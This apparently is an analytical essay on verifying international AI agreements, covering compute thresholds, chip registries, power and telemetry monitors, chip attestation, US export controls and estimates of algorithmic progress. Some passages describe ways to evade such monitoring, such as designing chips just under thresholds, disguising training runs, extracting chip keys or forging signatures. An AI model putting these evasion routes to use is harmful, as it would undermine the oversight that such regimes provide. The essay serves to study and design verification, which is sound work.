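# Does AI verification need to change its methods faster than arms control ever has?

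## What would AI inspectors check, and what might have to be revised?

Verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to make sure nobody diverts material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants and oversees the destruction of old stockpiles. In recent years researchers have drafted agreements that would limit or monitor the development of advanced AI, and these would need inspectors too. But chips, software and training methods change quickly, so an inspection method that works today may stop working before states have agreed on a replacement.

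No such agreement exists. At a Washington summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Associated Press, 2026). In November, President Xi called for cooperation on safety while President Trump rejected global regulation (*Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, Euronews, 2026). The US Treasury Secretary said afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). A limit on training would need inspectors, but an incident channel and a statement of principle do not.

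### A reference case

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes an agreement under which the United States and China would prohibit any AI training run on covered chips above a set amount of computation, unless the developer had declared it in advance and inspectors could monitor it. This compute threshold is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. National law would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A secretariat, a permanent technical staff run jointly by the two states, would receive a narrow set of those records, compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring, and ask for supervised access when something looked wrong.

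The bargain is modest because both sides can keep building, and each gets warning of what the other is doing. Even so, Daley assumes, without trying to prove it, that the two sides share an interest in avoiding surprise. A state that expected a lead in AI to become a lasting monopoly would have little reason to join. In practice, the regime would also need the cooperation of other countries that host chips and cloud services.

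Daley leaves the threshold open, and published proposals disagree widely about it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. The thresholds given for licensing or monitoring range from 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP, a thousandfold difference. Those for outright bans range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

### Why chips, data centers and computation

Inspectors need a claim they can check. They might be able to check "no undeclared run above 10^25 FLOP on these chips", but not "no dangerous AI". *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats turning goals into checkable claims as a central task for any cooperation between the two countries.

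Measuring what a model can do would be more direct. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say they would prefer limits on a model's abilities, but they use computation as an available proxy because nobody can confidently predict those abilities before training. Looking inside a finished model does not solve the problem either. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* judges present techniques inadequate for letting outsiders reliably verify a system's inner workings.

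Computation has practical advantages as a target for inspection. Frontier training needs enormous amounts of it, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that the amount has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects that someone has to buy, house, power and cool. Production is also concentrated in a few companies. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory those chips use, and only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print them. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think it feasible to track new chips from the factory onward.

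Large data centers are also hard to hide. Their capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size, so it can be spotted in satellite images. A site with 1,000 has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10,000 figure rests on a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also distinguishes large clusters, which monitors would very likely know about, from small secret data centers, which they might not.

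Inspectors in the reference case would therefore have to find undeclared data centers and check what happens inside the known ones. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an inspector inside a data center could match the chips' identifiers against the declared inventory, read logs of chip activity, add up the site's total capacity and look for signs of tampering. Energy use gives a rough estimate of the computation performed. A chip factory's floor area or number of lithography machines gives an upper limit on its output. Each of these methods can be cheated, for example by doctoring logs or hiding unauthorized hardware, so the paper recommends combining several.

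Some of these checks could start now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable today, but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes on-site visits as established and audits of the computing capacity that cloud companies provide to customers as novel. It suggests testing methods in export enforcement before a treaty requires them.

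Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, of which seven include on-site inspectors and seven include a registry of chip locations. The proposals overlap partly because the paper covers only agreements that work through hardware. Computation also remains a proxy for capability, and the relationship between the two changes as better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations.

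### Four levels of change

A method revision is any change to what inspectors measure, to the definitions and limits they apply, or to their procedures and equipment. The difficulty of a revision depends a good deal on which part of the agreement it changes. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes further than the reference case, with a ban above 10^24 FLOP and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP, but it is a full treaty text, so it shows where each kind of rule would appear.

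Article I sets out the draft's purpose, which is to commit states not to develop artificial superintelligence. The draft defines this as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The purpose of Daley's agreement would be mutual warning.

Limits and definitions turn the draft's purpose into something countable. Besides the FLOP figures, the draft defines a covered chip cluster as a group of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity. States must register these clusters and open them to monitoring. The wording can matter as much as the figures, because a developer could try to make a run look smaller on paper by using shorter, less precise numbers, which chips can process faster. To prevent this, the draft counts either the operations performed or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

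Procedures govern who reports what, and when. Under the draft, states hand over training code and data before a monitored run begins, update their chip registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions equipment and software for carrying this out, including power meters that detect tampering and devices that monitor traffic between chips. It also reports that experts disagree widely about mechanisms built into the hardware. Optimists expect production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists think a version that rival states could rely on is impossible.

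| Level | Example of a revision | Who normally has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Turning a duty to declare large training runs into a ban on them | Every state that the change will bind, usually with ratification at home |
| Limits and definitions | Lowering the compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP | States, though often by a lighter process if the figure sits in a technical annex |
| Inspection procedures | Requiring chip registers every 30 days instead of every 90 | States, usually through a council or joint commission, if the change adds to their duties |
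| Equipment and software | Replacing a power meter or patching the program that reads chip logs | Usually the secretariat, within rules that states have already approved |

A technical annex is the part of a treaty that holds lists, limits and procedures. States can agree in advance to change it by a vote of the executive council, the smaller group of states that supervises the secretariat, or by tacit acceptance, under which a change binds every state unless enough of them object before a deadline. Changing a treaty's purpose therefore usually requires states to consent again, while changing equipment usually doesn't. Many changes fall between these two, and whether they need new consent depends on what negotiators wrote.

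Procedures for revising limits and definitions can differ widely in speed. In the MIRI draft, the director-general, who heads the secretariat, may change FLOP thresholds and the size of a covered cluster immediately if delay would create a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the executive council approves it. The council initially consists of only the United States and China, and either can veto the change. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of states that coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use technology, decides everything by consensus. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how Russia has used that rule to impede updates to the group's control lists.

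Revising one rule can also require revising others. The MIRI cluster limit, for example, is tied to its compute thresholds. Sixteen H100s, running at half their peak speed in a low-precision format, need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, the banned scale. If the council lowered the ban tenfold, to 10^23, an owner of 16 unregistered chips could reach it in about ten weeks. Restoring the two-year wait would mean reducing the cluster limit to fewer than two H100s. Many more owners would then have to register, and inspectors would need procedures and instruments suited to much smaller sites.

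### Revision time and useful life

Revision time runs from the first sign that a method has failed to the use of its replacement in the field. It has five stages:

1. **Notice the failure.** Somebody has to see, for instance, that models trained below the threshold now do what only larger runs could do before. The MIRI draft relies partly on its monitored middle band of training runs for such evidence.
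2. **Devise a fix.** Technical staff work out a new limit, procedure or instrument and test it.
3. **Decide.** The secretariat, the council or the states adopt it.
4. **Bring it into force.** In the reference case the duties fall on companies through national law, so Washington and Beijing may each have to change their own rules.
5. **Put it into use.** Manufacturers build the instruments, inspectors learn to use them and sites install them.

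An emergency power like the director-general's speeds up the decision and, if states have agreed to be bound at once, its entry into force. It doesn't shorten the other stages, which can be long. The MIRI draft gives states 120 days at the outset just to locate, register and consolidate their clusters. Its authors think fitting existing chips with secure monitoring could take one to two years after the research is done, even if inspectors already know where the chips are.

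Useful life is the time a method or limit keeps doing its job before technical change defeats it. Koopmanschap and Barten have a closely related idea, the enforcement breaking point: the compute threshold, or equivalent measure, at which a policy loses its effectiveness. Theirs is a size and not a date, but a rate of change converts one into the other. If inspectors must be able to find clusters of size S today, the method fails below size B, and the size that matters shrinks by a factor g each year, then

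useful life in years = log(S/B) / log(g).

If a search method can find clusters as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents and the smallest cluster of concern is 100,000, the method will remain adequate for about 2.1 years if the smallest size of concern falls threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues use. However, Koopmanschap and Barten find that inspectors' monitoring of chips already inside a controlled facility does not weaken merely because the threshold falls, since they watch each chip individually and can have the power cut as a last resort.

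A verification method works only if its revision time is shorter than its useful life, because designers build each replacement for the technology of their own day, and that technology keeps changing while states deliberate. Suppose every method lasts three years from the start of its design, and work on the next begins only when the last one fails. If revision takes one year, inspectors have no working method for one year in every three. If it takes three years, each replacement is obsolete by the time it is ready, and inspectors never have a working method. Even when revision is fast enough, inspectors need early warning to avoid a gap, so that work on the replacement starts before the old method fails.

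### Is speed the real problem?

Wasil and colleagues studied five security agreements and concluded that rapid progress in AI may require governance structures that can adapt quickly. They cite the trouble that New START, the US-Russian nuclear arms treaty, had with hypersonic weapons and that the Biological Weapons Convention had with synthetic biology. They also want any AI governance body to have strong technical staff who can anticipate breakthroughs. Their cases are good evidence that treaties fall behind technology. But "may" is about as strong as their conclusion should be, because the cases don't measure how long a revision takes or how long an AI verification method would last.

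Panda and McKeon (2026), both nuclear specialists, accept in *Trust, but P(verify)* that the available technology has limited nuclear verification, but they argue that the main obstacles have been political, both within and between states, and expect the same for AI. Daley recounts an episode that supports this view. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would tolerate, and no seismologist had derived either one. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive inspection. But the two sides disagreed over inspections because seismographs could not always tell a test from an earthquake, so better instruments might have narrowed the disagreement.

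Daley argues that whether monitoring can keep pace with AI is only part of the problem, because better monitoring can also expose secrets that states want to protect.

These positions are less opposed than they look, because much of the time a revision takes is political. Governments have to agree to the change and bring it into force, and they can decline to do either. The positions differ over the cause of the delay. If governments are slow because they do not want the inspections, a quicker procedure will gain little, since they will refuse it or veto its results. If they are willing but the technology still changes faster than they can respond, a quicker procedure matters a great deal, and so does any method that needs revising less often. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis is purely technical, but they acknowledge that legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles may become the constraint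 before technical limits do.

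## How quickly do new chips put verification methods out of date?

A limit in operations per second applies to any chip, but whoever sets it bases the figure on the chips then on sale. Instruments depend on the hardware more directly. To convert a power meter's reading of a server's electricity use into an amount of computation, an inspector needs a conversion factor measured on that model of chip. A security feature may exist only in chips made after a certain year. A new generation of chips can therefore make an agreement's limits, conversion factors or instruments out of date even though its text hasn't changed.

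Nvidia released the A100 in 2020, the H100 in 2022 and its first Blackwell chips in 2024, and then promised a new design every year. Inspectors would have about a year for each revision if every new design made every method stop working. Some methods need years of engineering to adapt to a new chip, while others may need only a day or so of new measurements.

### The H100 as a unit

Scher and colleagues define one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. They also express it as total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second times the bit length of the numbers it multiplies. The H100's total processing performance is 989 × 16 = 15,824.

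The length of the numbers matters because chips work faster on shorter ones. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives the A100's top speed as 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit. If we counted only operations, the same chip would seem twice as powerful in 8-bit as in 16-bit. Its total processing performance is 4,992 in both formats, or about 0.32 of an H100.

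This works only while halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed. Suppose a designer devotes extra space to 4-bit arithmetic, and the new chip performs 1,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits but 8,000 trillion at 4 bits. Its total processing performance is 16,000 at 16 bits and 32,000 at 4 bits, so it could count as roughly one H100 or two. The draft's definitions don't specify which figure to use.

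For training runs, the draft has a different rule, which uses the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. If a developer performs 1.6 × 10^24 operations on 8-bit numbers, and each counts as half a 16-bit operation, the converted total is 0.8 × 10^24. That is below the 10^24 limit above which the draft bans training, but the run is still illegal because the actual number of operations is over the limit. The conversion is there for runs that use fewer operations on numbers longer than 16 bits, where the 16-bit equivalent is the higher count.

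Shorter formats therefore can't make a run look smaller, but they do let a cluster of a given registered size reach the ban sooner. A later cluster with the same total processing performance as sixteen H100s, running at half its peak speed on 4-bit numbers, would get there in one year instead of the two that the H100s take on 8-bit numbers. The wording of both limits would not change, but the margin between them would be halved. A 4-bit operation may also contribute less to training than a 16-bit one, in which case the count would overstate the run, which is a bigger problem for developers than for inspectors.

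Denser servers also make computing capacity easier to hide. The draft lists Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single rack holding 72 Blackwell chips, as an example of a covered chip cluster. Each chip performs about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the rack amounts to some 180 H100-equivalents, more than ten times the registration limit. Two eight-chip H100 servers just reach that limit, whereas seven Blackwell chips exceed it. The limit still marks the same capacity, but that capacity now fits in a fraction of a rack.

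A limit that counted chips would have aged much worse. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a Chinese system in which each Ascend 910 package contains two identical computing dies with shared memory. Inspectors counting chips would have to decide whether 384 packages were 384 chips or 768. The Ascend also does its 8-bit work on whole numbers and lacks dedicated support for the 8-bit floating-point format, so a limit that mentioned only that format would miss the Ascend's 8-bit work. A measure of capacity handles both problems (the draft also counts memory, because of training spread over several sites). With each generation, only the number of H100-equivalents that a new chip represents has to change, and a technician can measure that.

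### Four years of American chip limits

US export controls are an example of a limit that chip designers try to work around. The Commerce Department wrote the controls to keep advanced AI chips out of China, and it could change them without any other state's consent.

The first rule, of October 7, 2022, required a license for chips with both a score of at least 4,800 on what was in effect total processing performance and a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The A100 met both conditions, with 4,992 and exactly 600. Within about a month Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, with the same arithmetic speed but a connection slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, a similarly modified H100, followed in the spring. Chinese companies reportedly spent $5 billion on the two chips in 2023, from which *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) infers that they bought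 at least 200,000. Even if all of them were the weaker A800, they would amount to about 63,000 H100-equivalents.

The replacement rule came on October 17, 2023. It dropped the connection speed test, kept the 4,800 limit on total processing performance and added a limit on performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area. The density limit was meant to stop companies from getting around the rule with many smaller chips. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, stayed under the new limits with about 15% of the H100's 16-bit speed. But its memory was faster than the H100's, and fast memory matters a great deal for running a finished model.

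In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it would need a license for the H20 and for any chip with comparable memory or connection speeds, and it began granting licenses that summer. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much faster H200 if it paid the government a 25% fee. JD Supra, a legal news service, dates the rule that put this into effect to January 15, 2026. The text in the Federal Register (2026) replaces a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 in total processing performance and whose memory moves less than 6,500 gigabytes per second.

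| Change | What the limit measured | Time since the previous change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Arithmetic speed and connection speed, together | First rule |
| October 2023 | Total processing performance, alone and per unit of chip area | 12 months |
| April 2025 | Memory speed and connection speed | 18 months |
| January 2026 | Total processing performance and memory speed, as conditions for case-by-case review | 9 months |

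The table leaves out two different kinds of changes. The United States extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. In January 2025 it issued worldwide chip quotas, which the next administration withdrew in May before companies had to comply.

The 2022 limit on connection speed had a useful life of about one month and was revised about eleven months after the A800 appeared. The 2023 limits did better, keeping arithmetic speed down. They fell short mainly because buyers had come to care more about running models, and the H20 was well suited to that.

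The last interval is weak evidence about the pace of technology. The final rule came only 38 days after Trump's announcement, and no new chip had defeated the old rule. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control office, said that "Export controls should evolve with changes in technology", but the administration had changed its mind about what it wanted to sell. When a government wants to revise its own rule, five weeks can be enough to decide on the change and write it, but revising a treaty would require at least one other government to agree.

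An AI agreement would also be less exposed to the A800 workaround. Export officials judge each product separately, so a chip just below the threshold escapes control. The MIRI draft counts all the chips in a cluster together, so an owner gains nothing by buying three slower chips instead of one fast one. But it also has a threshold like the one Nvidia designed around in 2022. Chips in separate places count as one cluster if the connection between them exceeds 25 gigabits per second, and a manufacturer could sell equipment that runs just below that speed. To close this gap, the draft also includes any chips that owners network to work on the same task, a rule that is harder to evade on paper but also harder to check.

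### Inside the chip, beside it and outside it

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares methods by where the equipment sits. Features inside the chip could keep traces of its activity for confidential analysis and would give inspectors the closest view, but they would take the longest to deploy. Engineers have yet to produce thoroughly vetted designs for secure startup and protection against tampering, and chipmakers would then have to adopt them. Owners might have to replace chips that lack these features. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) judged that the vast majority of the methods it reviewed needed years of research and development before use. Two years later, Kimpson, Baker and Graham write that tamper-resistant readings and trustworthy monitoring software on the chip still do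 not exist.

Verification devices placed beside the chip can be added to hardware already in use. In one design, a secure processor next to an AI chip can save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. The MIRI draft allows one to two years for the fitting, so the whole process could take up to four years. Nvidia would release four more designs in that time if it kept to its promised pace. A device that taps the connectors of one server may not fit the next, and Baker and colleagues expect the strongest versions to also need redesigned hardware around the chip.

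Sensors outside the chip, such as power meters, avoid much of this because they don't rely on anything the operator controls. Baker and colleagues think data centers could add them to existing installations, although somebody would have to manufacture and install them and probably build separate, trusted computers to analyze the readings. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought inspectors would have difficulty telling workloads apart by power consumption when a state was trying to deceive them, but experiments since then have been more encouraging.

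Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current flowing to an AI chip, using a coil that picks up the magnetic field around the supply cable. The recordings covered idling, inference (running a finished model) and training. Kimpson then fitted a statistical model only to the permitted work, idling and inference, so that it would flag anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including disguised training. When run continuously, it detected all 188 hidden training episodes, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

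One alarm is too few to establish a rate. But if every chip in a 10,000-chip data center had such a monitor, and each monitor raised an alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 alarms an hour. They would need to combine readings from many chips before treating anything as suspicious.

The method's most useful property here is that it needs only a recording of permitted workloads, not a library of forbidden ones, so a technician can adapt it to a new chip by making another recording. That recording has to be complete and uncontaminated. When Kimpson left out the idling, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time, which made the failure obvious. A contaminated recording is worse, because the monitor can then miss prohibited training without raising any alarm on declared work. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the new recording before they could rely on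 the monitor for that chip.

It is less clear how much else would need recalibrating. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) collected the data for *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* on a single Nvidia H200 and say they have not established whether their results carry over to other designs. The best evidence on transfer comes from a method that reads the chip's own counters. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a monitor on eight Nvidia chip models and tested it on a ninth, repeating this for each of the nine. With undisguised workloads, the monitor was right every time on eight of the nine chip models and more than 99% of the time on the other, the B200, which is a Blackwell chip.

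That result is strong, but it is a weaker test of a new generation than it looks. Rahman and Tajdari held back the B200, but their training data still included two other Blackwell chips. The only chip whose whole generation was missing from the training data was a laptop model. All nine chips came from Nvidia, and a monitor trained on just one of them often did much worse on the others. An inspectorate would want to keep adding new chips to its data and would have to start again with Huawei's.

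Inspectors need to do more work to measure how much computation took place than to identify what kind it was. On an A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that the energy per operation varied about 13.5-fold with the number format. They conclude that power readings alone limit hidden computation only weakly, even with a perfect meter. Inspectors would need a new table of energy per operation for each new chip and number format. But these are changes to equipment and software, which a secretariat can usually make without new approval from the states.

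### Keys that stay in the chip

Counters and logs are of little use unless inspectors know where they came from. The usual solution is attestation, in which a chip reports on itself in a way that outsiders can check. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret number, called a private key, and gives inspectors the matching public key. The chip signs a message with its private key, and anyone with the public key can confirm which chip sent the message and that nobody has altered it. Rahman and Tajdari require such a signature, made with a key rooted in the hardware, before inspectors trust the counters their monitor reads.

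Scher and Thiergart call protecting the private key the main security issue for chips that report their own location, because anyone who extracts a chip's key can make that chip appear to be somewhere else. An attacker has to work on each chip to extract its key, but a mathematical method of forging signatures would be far worse. It would make every chip using the same scheme untrustworthy at once, without anyone touching the chips.

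This worry became more practical in December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They described no immediate threat to the public and said the newer US standards, which rest on different mathematics, were unaffected. Because they named no algorithm, the public can't tell whether the finding affects the keys in any AI chip. Both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

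A company can replace the keys in its software remotely, but it can't change a key that the manufacturer has fused into a chip, or the built-in code that checks the first piece of software at startup. An update may be able to add a newer signature scheme on top, but the chip accepts that update because of a signature under the old scheme. The new keys would therefore have to be in place before anyone can forge the old signatures, because after that a fake update looks just like a real one. Otherwise inspectors would have to visit the chips in person or stop relying on the chips' reports, and owners might have to replace the hardware.

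The damage also extends to older records. A forger could rewrite a signed log that has stayed in the data center, but not one already in the secretariat's archive. An inspectorate that collects logs promptly would leave fewer of them open to forgery.

Unlike the rest, this kind of ageing comes without warning. Chips get faster over years, and anybody can read the specifications. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported had always been there, but attestation could look sound until somebody found them. Designers can reduce the risk only in chips they haven't made yet, by adopting the newer standards now or by requiring two signatures based on unrelated mathematics.

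### Few makers and slow replacement

There is a good case that all this overstates the problem. So few companies make AI chips that an agreement could deal with new hardware at the factory, and Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production there as a last resort. Owners also keep their chips for years. Large cloud companies spread the cost of a server over five or six years, so a method that works on today's chips will still work on many of the chips in use when the next ones arrive.

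Concentration also helps with timing. A chip spends years in design before it goes on sale, and manufacturers could give inspectors its specifications and some samples early. The secretariat could then work out how many H100s the chip is equivalent to and make baseline recordings before the first delivery. The January 2026 export rule is a partial precedent. BIS says it requires independent testing in the United States of a product's performance and security before the product goes to China. Early access might remove the gap altogether for outside sensors and for the H100-equivalent unit.

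Slow chip replacement limits the reach of built-in checks. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million existing frontier AI chips, with no known owner for hundreds of thousands to millions of them. A feature added at the factory tomorrow would reach none of these chips. If total capacity tripled every year and nobody retired a chip, today's stock would still make up a ninth of the total after two years, far more than a violator would need. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude older and general-purpose chips without built-in security from their analysis. They suggest that measures outside the chip might cover these chips, but leave open whether such measures would work in every case.

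Concentration also creates a problem of trust, since a Chinese inspector would rely on security features designed by an American company, and an American inspector on Huawei's. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe challenges for checks inside the chip. One remedy is to scan a finished chip and compare its layout with the published design, but they list this as an open research problem. Even if it were solved, both sides would have to repeat the examination for each new design before either could rely on the chip's reports.

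## How fast does algorithmic progress weaken a limit on training computation?

Even if inspectors could count every operation on every new chip, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would allow more capable models each year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. They do this by improving model design, training methods and data. Scher and colleagues expect that by the time their draft treaty took effect, models trained at its 10^24 FLOP limit would be more capable, perhaps much more, than models trained with that much computation were in 2025. They give the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, as one example of a model just over the limit. If the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, another developer could match DeepSeek-R1 within the limit about fifteen months later.

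### The useful life of a threshold

The formula for the useful life of a search method also works for a compute threshold. Let L be the limit and D the computation that it would take today to train a model with the ability states want to prevent. The safety margin is m = D/L. If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor g each year, the same ability takes D/g^t after t years. The limit stops doing its job when that figure has fallen to L, which happens when g^T = m. Taking logarithms,

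T = ln(m) / ln(g).

If the limit is 10^24 FLOP and the dangerous ability takes 10^25 FLOP, then m = 10. The limit lasts about 2.1 years if g = 3 and half as long, about 1.05 years, if g = 9, because one year of ninefold gain equals two years of threefold gains.

Raising the margin m from 10 to 100 adds only 2.1 years at g = 3, and it requires lowering the limit to a tenth of its previous value. To keep the margin constant, states would have to cut the limit to a third of its value every year. At that rate, the threshold for the MIRI draft's ban would fall from 10^24 to 10^22, where the draft's monitoring now begins, in a little over four years.

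The safety margin, m, is also a guess, which is why Scher and colleagues set their limit low. If states overestimate m by a factor of three, and algorithms become three times more efficient each year (g = 3), the limit stays useful for one year less than they expect. If developers can already produce the dangerous ability with less computation than the limit allows, the limit will not prevent it even when the agreement is first signed.

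### Where the threefold figure comes from

The usual source for g = 3 is *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected results for more than 400 language models on three standard collections of text, and had enough information to use about 231 of the models, dating from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of text.

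A model's loss depends mainly on its number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), N, and the amount of text it learns from, D. Ho and colleagues fitted an equation of this form:

loss = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

The "effective" quantities N_eff and D_eff equal the real N and D in a reference year and then grow by a fixed percentage annually, so a later model behaves as though it were larger and trained on more data than it really was. Training computation is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective computation. Ho and colleagues tested about 90 versions of the equation on models they had held back.

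In the version Ho and colleagues prefer, the computation needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That puts g at about 2.7, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. A threshold with a tenfold margin would then last about 2.3 years, with a range of 1.2 to 4 years. The version they presented at the NeurIPS conference gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months for the halving time, so the same threshold could last anywhere from about seven months to six years.

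The range is so wide partly because developers adopted better algorithms and bigger training runs at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. The data also stop in 2023, which is old for this field, and cover only pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

### Newer estimates disagree

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress from general capability scores instead of loss. It uses Meta's LLaMA and LLaMA 2 model families to estimate how much capability increases with computation, then calculates how quickly the computation needed to reach a given capability fell in later models. The central estimates are a fourfold to eightfold reduction a year, with intervals that extend as low as 1, meaning no progress, and as high as 10. The calculation assumes that an innovation saves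 the same proportion of computation in small and large training runs, because the data were too sparse to test this.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption that an improvement saves the same proportion of computation at every scale, and found it false for the most important innovation. They trained small models, removed improvements one at a time and measured how much more computation it took to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than half of the computation. The exception was the transformer, the model design introduced in 2017 that nearly all language models now use. Its advantage over the older LSTM design grew from about 8-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one that took more computation.

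Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 2023 computing budgets and estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the transformer and a 2022 correction to how developers divide computation between a larger model and more text.

This matters because a treaty would hold the size of the run fixed. If an innovation saves more at larger scales, part of the apparent yearly progress comes from developers moving to bigger runs. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern transformers that use the same algorithm but ever more computation. Their efficiency rises 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. Developers working under a limit would already be using transformers, so that part of the historical trend would not continue for them, and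 their g could be well below 3. But the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the results have to be extrapolated a long way to reach 2023 budgets.

A forum post from February 2026, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, goes further, estimating that improvements to the core algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer itself, probably total less than tenfold, or around 30% a year. Its author disclaims any expertise and relies heavily on Gundlach and colleagues, so this isn't independent confirmation. The post is more useful on data. It compares OpenAI's GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a recent program that matches it for $73. The author's rough breakdown of the 600-fold saving attributes a factor of 5 to better learning algorithms, 8 to better data, and the rest to cheaper hardware and more efficient use of it.

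Better data helps developers stay under a limit on operations, while cheaper hardware doesn't. A 40-fold gain from algorithms and data over seven years is about 1.7-fold a year. Some of the better data now comes from other models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The computation used for the larger model doesn't count toward the smaller one's total unless the rules include it.

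| Estimate | Yearly gain, g | Useful life with a tenfold margin |
|---|---|---|
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4 to 8 | 1.1 to 1.7 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 2.3 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 3.1 years |
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, algorithms and data, 2019–2026 | 1.7 | 4.4 years |

The estimates don't all measure the same thing, so averaging them would be a mistake. The first uses broad capability, which is closer than loss to what a treaty is meant to limit. The others are better evidence that progress at a fixed scale is slower than the headline rate. Two years is a reasonable middle figure for negotiators to plan on, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

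### Sudden jumps

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress comes in bursts, with long periods of small refinements between rare changes of design. If g were steady, and everyone knew that efficiency tripled each year, states could at least agree in advance on a schedule of cuts to the limit.

Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed for a given performance 7.2-fold (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. If a similar innovation appeared just after a treaty with a tenfold margin came into force, the margin would drop to about 1.4. At g = 3, the limit would then remain useful for less than four months instead of 2.1 years. If the reduction were 45.7-fold, the limit would fail immediately. By comparison, even the United States, acting alone, took about eleven months to respond to Nvidia's A800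 chip.

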